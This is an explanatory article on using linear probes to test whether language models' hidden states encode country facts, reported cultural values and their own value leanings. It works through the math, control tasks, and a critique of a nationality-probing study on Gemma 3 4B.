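# Probing language models for knowledge of country-specific facts and values, and the limits of linear probes

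## Hidden states, linear probes, and three things a probe might look for

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to a language model's internal numbers to predict some property of a text, such as the country it concerns. If the predictions are also accurate on texts not used in the fitting, the property is decodable, meaning that a simple formula can extract information about it from the internal numbers. Researchers use probes to study whether language models hold facts about countries, whether they hold information about what people in those countries value, and whether they have a cultural default of their own. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers.

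### From text to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. The running version of that list, which each layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

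$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The two added terms come from the two halves of a layer. Attention moves information from one token's residual stream to another's, while the feed-forward half works on each token separately. In these models, attention draws only on the current token and the ones before it (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). In the sentence "In Indonesia the host thanked the guest", the hidden state at "host" can therefore carry information about Indonesia, but the hidden state at "In" cannot. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

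Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that hidden states range from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. They also point out that rotating the whole space, and adjusting the model's weights to match, would not change the model's behaviour. No single number in the list is therefore special, so researchers look for directions, meaning weighted combinations of all the numbers. Another reason to use a linear probe is that each layer, leaving aside a rescaling step, takes its input from the residual stream through weighted sums. A linear probe is also a weighted sum, so it picks up information in a format that later layers could use, though this doesn't show that they do use it.

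Researchers probe a model instead of just grading its answers mainly because a wrong answer has several possible causes. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, note that a model may give wrong advice about a country's customs because it lacks the knowledge, or because something else in the prompt overrode what it knew. According to Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, missing knowledge calls for more data or training, whereas better elicitation may be enough if the knowledge is present but dormant. Questions about values are harder still because models often decline to answer them. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, asked small models survey questions, instructing them to answer as a person from a given country. Llama refused 10% of the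 time under a short instruction and 30% under a detailed one, and 40% of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6, the middle of a ten-point scale.

### Building a probe

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose texts and label them. Khanuja and colleagues drew on 4,334 short statements about the cultures of 22 countries, with the country as the label, and took the country names out so that the probe could not simply detect the name.
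2. Run the language model on each text. The model stays frozen, meaning that none of its weights change.
3. Save the hidden state at one layer and one token position. Arif and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, where the hidden state depends on the prompt alone. Researchers usually repeat the exercise at many layers, because a property may be decodable at some and not at others.
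4. Fit the probe on part of the saved hidden states.
5. Score it on the rest. A common variant, five-fold cross-validation, splits the data into five parts and lets each part serve once as the test set.

Belinkov stresses that a probe's score depends on the probe and the labelled texts as well as the language model, so careful studies add comparisons such as control tasks and text baselines.

Every linear probe with a single output computes the score $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the saved hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The three common types differ in how they obtain $w$.

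Logistic regression suits yes-or-no labels. It turns the score into a probability,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and picks the weights that minimise $-\sum_i [\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,]$, where $y_i$ is 1 if text $i$ has the property and 0 if it does not. Confident mistakes cost the most. For more than two countries the probe keeps one set of weights per country and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

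Ridge regression suits numerical labels, such as an unemployment rate. It minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The penalty matters because a hidden state may have several thousand numbers while the researcher has a few hundred texts, and many different weightings then fit the training texts perfectly. Logistic probes usually include the same penalty. Ridge regression also works with yes-or-no labels coded as numbers, which is how Arif and colleagues use it.

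The difference-of-means direction needs no optimisation at all:

$$w = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

The difference-of-means direction is the average hidden state of the texts with the property minus the average of the texts without it. A probe can classify a new text by which side of the midpoint between the two averages its hidden state falls on along this direction, which is the same as assigning the text to the nearer average. The "centroid probe" in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) uses this rule.

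### A worked example

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and a researcher wanted to tell sentences about Indonesia from sentences about Canada. The values below are invented.

| Sentence | Country | Hidden state | $w \cdot h$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training* | | | | |
| The ferry left Surabaya at noon. | Indonesia | (2, 2) | 6 | |
| Rendang takes hours to cook. | Indonesia | (4, 2) | 10 | |
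| Snow closed the road to Banff. | Canada | (1, 0) | 2 | |
| The Senate sits in Ottawa. | Canada | (1, 2) | 4 | |
| *Held out* | | | | |
| The batik dried in the sun. | Indonesia | (3, 1) | 7 | Indonesia |
| The guests left their shoes at the door. | Indonesia | (1, 3) | 5 | Canada |
| Maple sap runs in March. | Canada | (2, 0) | 4 | Canada |
| The puck hit the post. | Canada | (0, 2) | 2 | Canada |

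The average training state is (3, 2) for Indonesia and (1, 1) for Canada, so the difference of means is $w$ = (2, 1). The cut-off is 5.5, the dot product of $w$ with the midpoint between the averages, (2, 1.5). The probe classifies three of the four held-out sentences correctly and misclassifies the one about shoes, which could describe a home in either country. A logistic probe with the same weights and $b$ = −5.5 would give the batik sentence a probability of 0.82 of being about Indonesia and the shoe sentence 0.38.

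Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, here 75%. It makes a probe look better than it is when one label is rare. For example, if 18 texts in 100 have a property, a probe that always predicts its absence is right 82% of the time.

Macro-F1 guards against this by scoring each class separately and averaging the scores. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of texts belonging to the class that the probe found). Indonesia has precision 1 and recall 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Canada has precision 0.67 and recall 1, so its F1 is 0.80. Macro-F1 is their average, 0.73. With the 22 countries of Khanuja and colleagues, random guessing would score about 4.5%, so how good a score is depends on the number of classes.

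AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a probe ranks texts, regardless of the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the probe's direction ranks both Indonesian sentences (7 and 5) above both Canadian ones (4 and 2), so AUROC is 1. Accuracy is 75% because the cut-off is in the wrong place.

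For numerical labels the usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

If three countries have unemployment rates of 4, 6 and 8% and the probe predicts 5, 6 and 7%, R² is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. Predicting the average every time gives an R² of 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on held-out data.

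### Reading, changing and asking

Fitting a probe does not change the language model, so even a perfect score cannot show that the model relies on the information. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of mythological knowledge in 18 open models, explicitly distinguishes encoding information from using it and pairs its probes with causal experiments. In such an experiment, called an intervention, researchers change hidden states or attention during processing to see whether the output changes. Activation patching replaces hidden states from one prompt with those from another. Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the hidden states to push the output towards a property, as in $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Some studies build steering directions from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite hidden states as a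 small number of active features that people can often interpret.

"Probing" can mean reading a model's hidden states or questioning the model with prompts, and the two meanings are regularly confused in this field. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) used prompts and fitted no classifier to hidden states. It turned survey questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences in 13 languages and compared how strongly three multilingual models favoured opposite words for the blank, such as "important" or "unimportant" after "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is". The "knowledge probing" in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) also uses prompts, in the form of multiple-choice questions such as which nationality goes with the Holi festival. The "scenario-based probing" of Dang and colleagues reads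 the probabilities that a model gives to the answer letters A and B, which is finer-grained than reading its prose but still measures output. Here "probing" means reading hidden states unless stated otherwise.

### Country facts, reported values and the model's own leaning

A probe can only find what its labels describe, and studies of countries often treat labels for quite different things as if they were the same. A custom about gifts illustrates the differences. According to Cultural Atlas' *Indonesian Culture*, an online etiquette guide, people in Indonesia do not open gifts as soon as they receive them. Arif and colleagues built a test item from this custom. A guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model must answer whether the host should open it right away or later.

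A country fact is a statement about a country that is true or false regardless of what anyone values. Examples include Indonesia's location and whether most Indonesian hosts set a present aside instead of opening it on the spot. To probe for the second fact, a researcher could label statements such as "hosts in Indonesia usually open presents on the spot" as true or false and fit a probe to the labels. This method is similar to the one used for truth probes.

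Reported values are what surveys or ethnographic sources say the people of a country value. The question here is whether Indonesians think a host should wait to open a present. The answer is also a fact, but one about opinion, which can differ from behaviour, as when people keep up a custom they privately find tiresome. A suitable label would be the share of Indonesians who call it rude to open a present at once. The line in Cultural Atlas, listed under etiquette, could describe either behaviour or opinion, and much of the material behind cultural benchmarks is ambiguous in the same way.

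The model's own leaning is the value position it expresses or acts on when no country or persona is specified. Without the sentence "This interaction takes place in Indonesia" in the prompt, the model still has to recommend something. If it recommends opening the present at once, that shows a leaning, which is compatible with perfect knowledge of what Indonesians do and think. The labels for a probe of this leaning have to come from the model's own behavior, such as the advice it goes on to give, because no survey can supply them.

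A probe that uses survey results as labels can show that a model carries information about what Indonesians value, but not that the model shares those values or would act on them. The same distinction matters when prompting a model. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) ask four models to estimate survey answers for "a population of adults" with no country or year, for a named country, and for a named country in a given year. Comparing the first condition with the others separates a model's default answers from its estimates for a particular society. But even in the first condition, the model is estimating what people in general would answer, which is a little different from taking a side itself.

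### The World Values Survey and its map

The usual reference for reported values is the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political, economic, religious and cultural values. According to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page, it has run in waves since 1981 in over 120 countries, and the eighth wave began in January 2024. Most of the probing literature relies on the seventh. The European Values Study's *new dataset versions* notice describes a joint file that combines the seventh wave with the European Values Study's own survey and covers more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries and regions between 2017 and 2022.

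Researchers often reduce a country's survey answers to two numbers, its coordinates on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how much weight people give to religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise tolerance, gender equality and participation. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators behind the map: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, the acceptability of homosexuality and of abortion, national pride, post-materialism (a preference for goals such as free speech over goals such as stable prices) and an index of autonomy. Factor analysis, which summarises many correlated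 answers in a few dimensions, gives each respondent two scores, and a country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' scores. Daryani and colleagues use a simpler rule, an equal-weight average of standardised answers, so that they can place survey respondents and language models on the map in the same way.

Two coordinates leave out a lot about a country. None of the ten indicators concerns gifts, so for a custom like the Indonesian one, researchers turn to ethnographic guides, which don't have survey responses to support each claim. Countries' positions also shift between survey waves, so a label taken from the map applies to a particular wave. A national average also hides differences between groups within a country. For example, according to Cultural Atlas, Chinese Indonesians may decline a gift two or three times before accepting it.

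## What a high or a low probe score means

A probe can score well because it memorised its training texts or because the texts reveal the answer, even if the language model has inferred nothing about the country. It can also score badly on information that the model holds in a form the probe can't read. Belinkov illustrates the difficulty of interpreting scores with an imaginary score of 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without something to compare it with.

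### Why accuracy on the training texts proves nothing

Suppose a researcher has one hidden state $h_i$ for each of $p$ texts. Each hidden state is a list of $N$ numbers, and each text has a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1. To fit the training labels exactly, a linear probe needs weights $w$ such that $w \cdot h_i = y_i$ for every text. This gives $p$ equations in $N$ unknowns. If $N$ is at least as large as $p$, and no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution whatever the labels are, whether they record each text's country or the results of coin flips.

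In 1965 Thomas Cover published a count that also covers larger numbers of texts. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Let $C(p, N)$ be the number of ways to label $p$ points so that a flat boundary through the origin can separate the two classes, and add one more point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in two ways if some separating boundary passes exactly through the new point, since a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for $C(p, N-1)$ labellings. Therefore

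$$C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1)$$

and, since a single point can have either label,

$$C(p, N) = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \binom{p-1}{i}$$

There are $2^p$ possible labellings. The formula gives all of them when $p \le N$ and exactly half when $p = 2N$. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), a textbook, explains that in high dimensions the share drops sharply around $p = 2N$, so $2N$ is a good measure of how many random labels a linear probe can fit. The constant $b$ in a probe counts as one more dimension.

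The count assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. Otherwise fewer labellings are separable, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes. In the earlier worked example, the hidden states of the four training sentences have two numbers each, which makes $N = 3$ with the constant, and the formula gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. But three of the states, (1, 2), (2, 2) and (4, 2), lie on one line, and no straight cut can separate the middle one from the other two, so only 12 labellings are separable. Real hidden states have regularities too, so Cover's number is an upper limit for them. Small data sets usually reach that limit anyway, because the hidden states of a few hundred distinct texts in several thousand dimensions will usually be linearly independent, and then every labelling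 is separable.

Cover also considered new points. A new point's label is ambiguous if boundaries that fit the training data perfectly can put it on either side. By Orhan's argument, the share of separable labellings that leave a new point ambiguous is $C(p, N-1)/C(p, N)$, which equals 1 whenever $p$ is smaller than $N$. With fewer texts than dimensions, a perfect fit therefore does not determine the label of any new text. The penalty on large weights picks one of infinitely many boundaries, and only a test on held-out texts can show whether that boundary classifies new texts well.

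### Control tasks and selectivity

High held-out accuracy can also be misleading. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or adverb, from its hidden state. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word from its hidden state can learn a list ("dog: noun") from the labels. The list will work on new sentences even if the model has learned no grammar.

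To measure how far a probe can get this way, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, drawn in proportion to the real frequencies, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. Since most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, a probe can do well on this task, but only by memorising it word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

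$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The probes were trained on hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, using about 40,000 sentences. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multilayer perceptron, a small neural network that can draw curved boundaries, reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on the real tags may only mean that it memorises better. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help. Even the linear probe memorises a lot, since random guessing among 45 tags would score far below 71.2%.

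Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

Belinkov remarks that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. A control task needs something that recurs in both the training and the test texts, and in studies of countries, the country names can serve this purpose. Suppose a probe predicts from a sentence whether the country it concerns ranks high or low on self-expression values. A suitable control would divide the countries into two fixed random groups, train a probe to predict the group, and test it on new sentences about the same countries. If the probe does as well on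 the random groups as on the real ones, it may only have learned which label goes with each country.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by telling early states from late ones. The paper uses two controls to test for this. One gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. Compared with this shuffled control, the real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for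 a Qwen model, so they use some information besides position.

A high score on a control task partly reflects information in the model's hidden states, not only what the probe learned by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads parts of speech by prompting the language model, and other tests in the paper suggested that this kind of probe learns little by itself. It still scored 74.48% on random tags. The paper's explanation is that hidden states can contain information about labels even when those labels are random. Hidden states identify words, and the word determines the random tag.

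Researchers also use the term "control task" loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, but omits the rule that the same word always keeps the same label. Read literally, that description could mean just shuffling the labels, which is a very different test.

### Strong probes, simple probes and the length of a message

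Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. They take the purpose of probing to be the estimation of mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the hidden state $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty measured in bits. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but the average error of any probe $q$, in the form of its cross-entropy, can only overestimate it. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound:

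$$I(T; R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A probe that predicts better gives a tighter bound on how much information the hidden states contain, so a researcher who wants to measure that information should use the best probe available, however complex. On this view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the hidden states containing the answer.

Pimentel and colleagues then apply the argument to probing itself. A hidden state is a function of the sentence, and processing cannot add information, so hidden states cannot hold more information about a label than the sentence does. They instead compare hidden states with the output of a control function, which removes the context and keeps only the identity of the word. BERT, a language model from Google, gave a higher estimate of part-of-speech information than this control in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical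 relations between words, BERT's estimate was higher in every language, but by 12% at most.

The argument is correct about information, but it doesn't address whether the model has learned facts about countries, which is what most people want to find out. The sentence "The batik dried in the sun" points to Indonesia for a reader who knows what batik is, and mutual information is defined as if the reader had that knowledge. Whether a language model has it depends on whether the model turns the word into a representation that a probe with no information about batik can classify as Indonesian. So the question has to include a restriction on the probe. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the need for a formal account of how easy information is to extract.

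Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a representation that encodes the knowledge and a probe that learned the task, and show that it also makes sense in information-theoretic terms. They find that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent criteria and mostly favour the same probes in experiments, so the disagreement is smaller in practice than in philosophy.

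*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that counts both the quality of a probe and the effort needed to achieve it. In its setup, Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is about 0.15 bits when $p$ is 0.9 and 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5. But Bob doesn't have the probe at the start, so the message needs extra bits to convey it.

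In the version that is easier to carry out, the online code, Alice divides the labels into $S$ blocks and sends the first, a small one with $n$ labels, without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Alice and Bob then both fit the same probe to that block, use it to encode the next block, refit on everything so far, and continue to the last block. If $q_s$ is the probe fitted to the first $s$ blocks, the total length is

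$$L = n \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \text{ in block } s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{s-1}(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

The message is mostly short if the probe learns the pattern from a few examples, but long if it has to memorise word after word. Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large two-layer network, the kind of probe that had looked unselective. On ELMo's first layer, its accuracy was close for real and random tags, at 97.5% and 91.9%, but the online messages took 96 and 515 kilobits. Their other method, which explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave 85 and 470 kilobits. The ranking also held across ten probe sizes, whereas accuracy-based selectivity depends heavily on the size chosen.

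A strong probe is needed to support a claim that a property is missing from the hidden states, because a weak one may just have failed to find it. To support a claim that the model has computed the property, researchers need a simple probe or a measure, such as description length, that penalizes complexity. Most claims about countries and cultures are of this second kind, so linear probes are preferable here, but they still need controls.

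### Held-out texts that are not really new

A random split can leak training data into the test set when some texts are nearly identical. Suppose a data set contains both "Rendang takes hours to cook" and "It takes hours to cook rendang". If 80% of the texts are used for training, there is about a one-in-three chance that one sentence ends up in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe can then classify the test sentence from an association with the word "rendang" learned in training, so its held-out accuracy partly measures memorization.

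A grouped split fixes this by keeping related texts in the same subset. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) used one in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, where they trained language models on distances between pairs of places. Because the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, they always assigned both directions of a pair to the same subset.

Which groups to hold out depends on the claim. To show that a probe works on new wordings, it is enough to hold out whole prompt templates. To show that the language model contains knowledge of which country a dish belongs to, the researcher has to hold out dishes, because otherwise the probe may have learned about rendang from its training labels. A probe for a property of countries, such as religiosity, needs held-out countries. This test is demanding because a data set with thousands of sentences may cover only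 22 countries, which gives it only 22 independent cases.

### British and Chinese personas in Gemma 3 4B

*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* reports several of these controls and shows how a probe can pass them all without answering the main question. The researchers had Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, write introductions to research articles in the role of a British or a Chinese academic. They combined 45 prompt templates with six personas to get 270 texts, half of them from British personas. The three personas for each nationality were a student, a postdoctoral researcher with a background in English-medium teaching, and one with a background in Chinese-medium teaching.

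For each text, they averaged the hidden states of the generated tokens, excluding the prompt, which gave one list of 2,560 numbers per layer. They fitted logistic regression to 216 texts and held out 54 for a single final test. The probe did best at layer 18, where its cross-validated accuracy was 0.968 and it classified all 54 held-out texts correctly.

With 216 training texts in 2,560 dimensions, a perfect fit to the training set would have been uninformative. The held-out result is strong evidence that the persona's nationality is certainly decodable, because coin flips would get 54 out of 54 right only about once in 18 quadrillion attempts. The study draws the stronger conclusion that the signal is "not reducible to prompt wording or lexical overlap", and that the model encodes rhetorical patterns which differ by nationality but barely show in its writing. The assessment of the controls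 below is inferred from the published design and does not come from the study itself.

| Control | Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out texts | 54 of 54 correct | A fit due only to the number of dimensions | Any cue that training and test texts share |
| Shuffled labels, 100 times | 0.499 | Faults such as test labels reaching the training set | Memorisation of the six personas |
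| Text baseline from words and word pairs | 0.371 | Obvious giveaway words | Subtler cues in the text |
| Transfer between families of templates | 0.589 to 0.933 | Cues tied to one family of prompts | The persona instruction, which all families share |

The study subtracts the accuracy on shuffled labels from the accuracy on real labels and reports the difference, 0.469, as selectivity, citing Hewitt and Liang. Their control task instead gives a word such as "dog" the same random tag in the training and test sentences, so a probe can succeed by memorizing the tags. Shuffled labels have no connection with the texts, so memorizing them doesn't help a probe predict the labels of new texts. Its accuracy will be about 0.5 on any balanced data set, and subtracting that only shows how far the real probe is above chance.

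A control task is possible here because the six personas recur across templates. The researchers could divide the personas into two groups of three without regard to nationality, keep the groups fixed, and train the probe to tell them apart. There are ten such divisions, including British against Chinese. By Cover's count, a linear probe can separate six points in 2,560 dimensions in any way, so a probe that only detects which persona the prompt asked for should score highly on all ten. The published results give some support to this. The same procedure predicted two other attributes stated in the prompt, the persona's role (student or postdoctoral researcher) and the medium of instruction, with accuracies of 0.940 and 0.884 respectively.

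The text baseline, a classifier trained on how often words and pairs of words occur in each text, scored oddly far below chance. If the texts contained no clue to nationality, it should be right half the time, but its cross-validated accuracy was 0.371. A set of 216 independent coin flips would come out that low less than once in a thousand attempts.

Paired templates would explain this. Each template produced six texts on the same subject and presumably in similar words, three of them British and three Chinese. For any British text in the test portion, the other five from its template are two British and three Chinese, so a classifier that matches texts by wording will match it mostly to Chinese ones. Copying the label of one of those five at random would be right 40% of the time, close to the observed 37%. The study describes a split balanced by label and mentions no grouping by template,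 which fits this explanation. Leakage between training and test texts normally inflates scores, but it lowers them when near-identical texts have opposite labels.

The figure of 0.371 is therefore a poor measure of what the texts reveal, and the gap between it and 0.968 is less impressive than it looks. A split grouped by template would remove the distortion. The study calls this classifier a "skyline", but Belinkov uses that term for an upper bound, such as the score of a model trained specifically to predict the label from the text. A classifier based on word counts from 216 texts is far from an upper bound, and a stronger one might find differences that it missed. Template leakage cannot explain the probe's high score, though, because it would have lowered that score too.

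The most informative control is transfer between prompt templates. The researchers trained a probe on one of three families of templates and tested it on another. Five of the six combinations scored above 0.844, and one fell to 0.589, not much better than guessing. So the probe generally does not depend on the topic or phrasing of particular prompts. But every family uses the same six personas, so a probe that detects the persona would transfer too.

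The probe could have detected the persona instruction itself. The instruction to write as a British or Chinese academic stayed in the model's context while it wrote, so attention could carry it into every new token. Leaving the prompt tokens out of the average does not remove information that attention has already copied into later tokens. The study's own findings make this explanation more likely. If the text reveals nothing about nationality, the probe must be getting it from the prompt, the only other input, and the British and Chinese versions of a prompt differ by design only in the persona.

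The study finds some differences in style, but only where the probe's signal is strongest. In those short windows, 3.4% of the British cases and 2.3% of the Chinese ones contain hedges such as "perhaps". In the full sentences, hedges are more common in the Chinese texts (8.3%) than in the British ones (6.6%), but the difference is not statistically significant. Since the probe selected the windows, the pattern within them may reflect the probe more than how the model writes.

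The researchers could largely settle the matter by feeding the 270 finished texts back into Gemma without the persona, saving the hidden states again, and training and testing a new probe with templates grouped. If accuracy stayed near 0.968, the texts would contain signs of nationality that the model's hidden states encode, as the study proposes. If it fell to about 0.5, the original probe was detecting the persona instruction. They could also put the Chinese persona in front of a text written under the British one and check whether the original probe's prediction matches the persona or the text. Both tests would take little compute because the model wouldn't have to generate new text.

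### A country feature that no straight line can find

Low scores can be just as misleading. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, published a puzzle about a small text classifier. A ready-made encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer network then decides whether the text has each of eight features: a number, a question, a colour, food, sentiment, a country, a person and a body part. The network is more than 95% accurate on each feature. The puzzle is to work out how one of the network's inner layers, which represents each text as 64 numbers, stores these features.

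On that layer, linear probes for seven features reach an AUROC of at least 0.995, but the linear probe for "country" scores 0.487, no better than guessing. A small neural network trained on the same 64 numbers scores 0.987, so the layer does contain the information. The classifier encodes country along the same direction as food, using the sign of a text's position for food and its distance from zero for country.

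Let $z = w_{\text{food}} \cdot h$ be a text's position along the food axis, measured from the middle. The values below are invented to show the pattern.

| Text | Food | Country | $z$ | $z^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We had soup in Peru. | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| The train crossed Peru. | no | yes | −1 | 1 |
| The soup was too hot. | yes | no | 3 | 9 |
| The train was late. | no | no | −3 | 9 |

A linear probe on this axis computes $az + b$, which either rises or falls steadily as $z$ grows. The country texts lie between the two other texts, so in either case each country text scores higher than one of them and lower than the other. The AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5.

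The usual fitting methods do no better. The average $z$ is 0 for both the country texts and the rest, so the difference of means is also 0. Logistic regression fails too. The data are symmetric, so weights of $a$ and $-a$ give the same loss. Since the loss has only one minimum, it must be at $a = 0$, where the probe gives every text a probability of 0.5.

Squaring removes the sign and keeps the distance from zero. The country texts now have the value 1 and the others 9, so a cut-off at 5 separates them perfectly. In the actual puzzle, the squared position along the food axis predicts "country" with an AUROC of 0.976. The 1,500 texts divide almost evenly among the four combinations (365 with both food and a country, 368 with neither, 386 with food only and 381 with a country only), so this result doesn't come from food texts tending to mention countries.

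Someone who did not know about the food axis could find it with a quadratic probe, which adds products of pairs of numbers to the score:

$$s(h) = h^\top A h + w \cdot h + b$$

The squared projection is the special case $A = -w_{\text{food}} w_{\text{food}}^\top$, which gives $-(w_{\text{food}} \cdot h)^2$. A probe with $A$ fitted to the eight directions in which the hidden states vary most scores 0.973. One direction dominates the fitted $A$, and its cosine similarity with the food direction is 0.87, where 1 would mean the same direction.

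The extra flexibility also makes it easier for a quadratic probe to memorise its training data. The probe learns a weight for each distinct product of two inputs, which means 2,080 weights for 64 numbers and about 3.3 million for the 2,560 numbers of Gemma 3 4B. Cover's count applies to these products as it does to ordinary dimensions, so a quadratic probe on all 2,560 numbers could memorise almost any data set in this field. Reducing the hidden states to a few directions first, as in the puzzle, keeps the number of products manageable but may discard the feature.

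The puzzle is a toy example, and its "country" feature is only whether a text mentions a country, not which one. It proves that a network can represent a feature that linear probes miss completely, but it doesn't show how often language models do this.

### Low scores in language models

There is a mathematical reason to expect at least some linear features in language models. A model computes its next-token probabilities from dot products between the final hidden state $h$ and one vector $u$ for each token, so

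$$\log \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})} = h \cdot (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})$$

If a model correctly answers yes or no to the question "Is this text about Indonesia?", then its final hidden state after the question must separate texts about Indonesia from other texts along one direction. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear properties of this kind, such as whether a text is in English. It proves that, under certain conditions, they hold either in all models that give the same next-token probabilities or in none of them, even though those models may differ internally. But these results concern the last layer after the question, so the feature need not be linear in the middle layers, or at a token where nothing has prompted the model to work out the country.

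The map study by Xia and colleagues directly compares two kinds of probe. They invented a map 100 kilometres square with 1,024 places, then continued training a small Qwen model on sentences that gave the distance and direction between pairs of places but no coordinates. They probed the hidden states of the place names with linear regression and with a small neural network.

| What the probe predicts | Linear probe, R² | Nonlinear probe, R² | Average error, linear and nonlinear |
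|---|---|---|---|
| East–west coordinate of a place | 0.97 | 1.00 | 3.61 and 0.78 km |
| East–west position at each step of a route | 0.68 | 0.99 | 11.97 and 1.84 km |
| Distance between two places | 0.20 | 1.00 | 17.89 and 0.85 km |

The worst linear score, for distance, is the least informative about how the model stores places, because distance is not a linear function of coordinates. Mirroring a map flips the coordinates along one axis but leaves every distance unchanged, so for places scattered evenly over a square, distance has no linear correlation with any coordinate. A linear probe given the exact coordinates of both places would score an R² of about 0. The nonlinear probe may itself be computing distance from coordinates that the model stores linearly.

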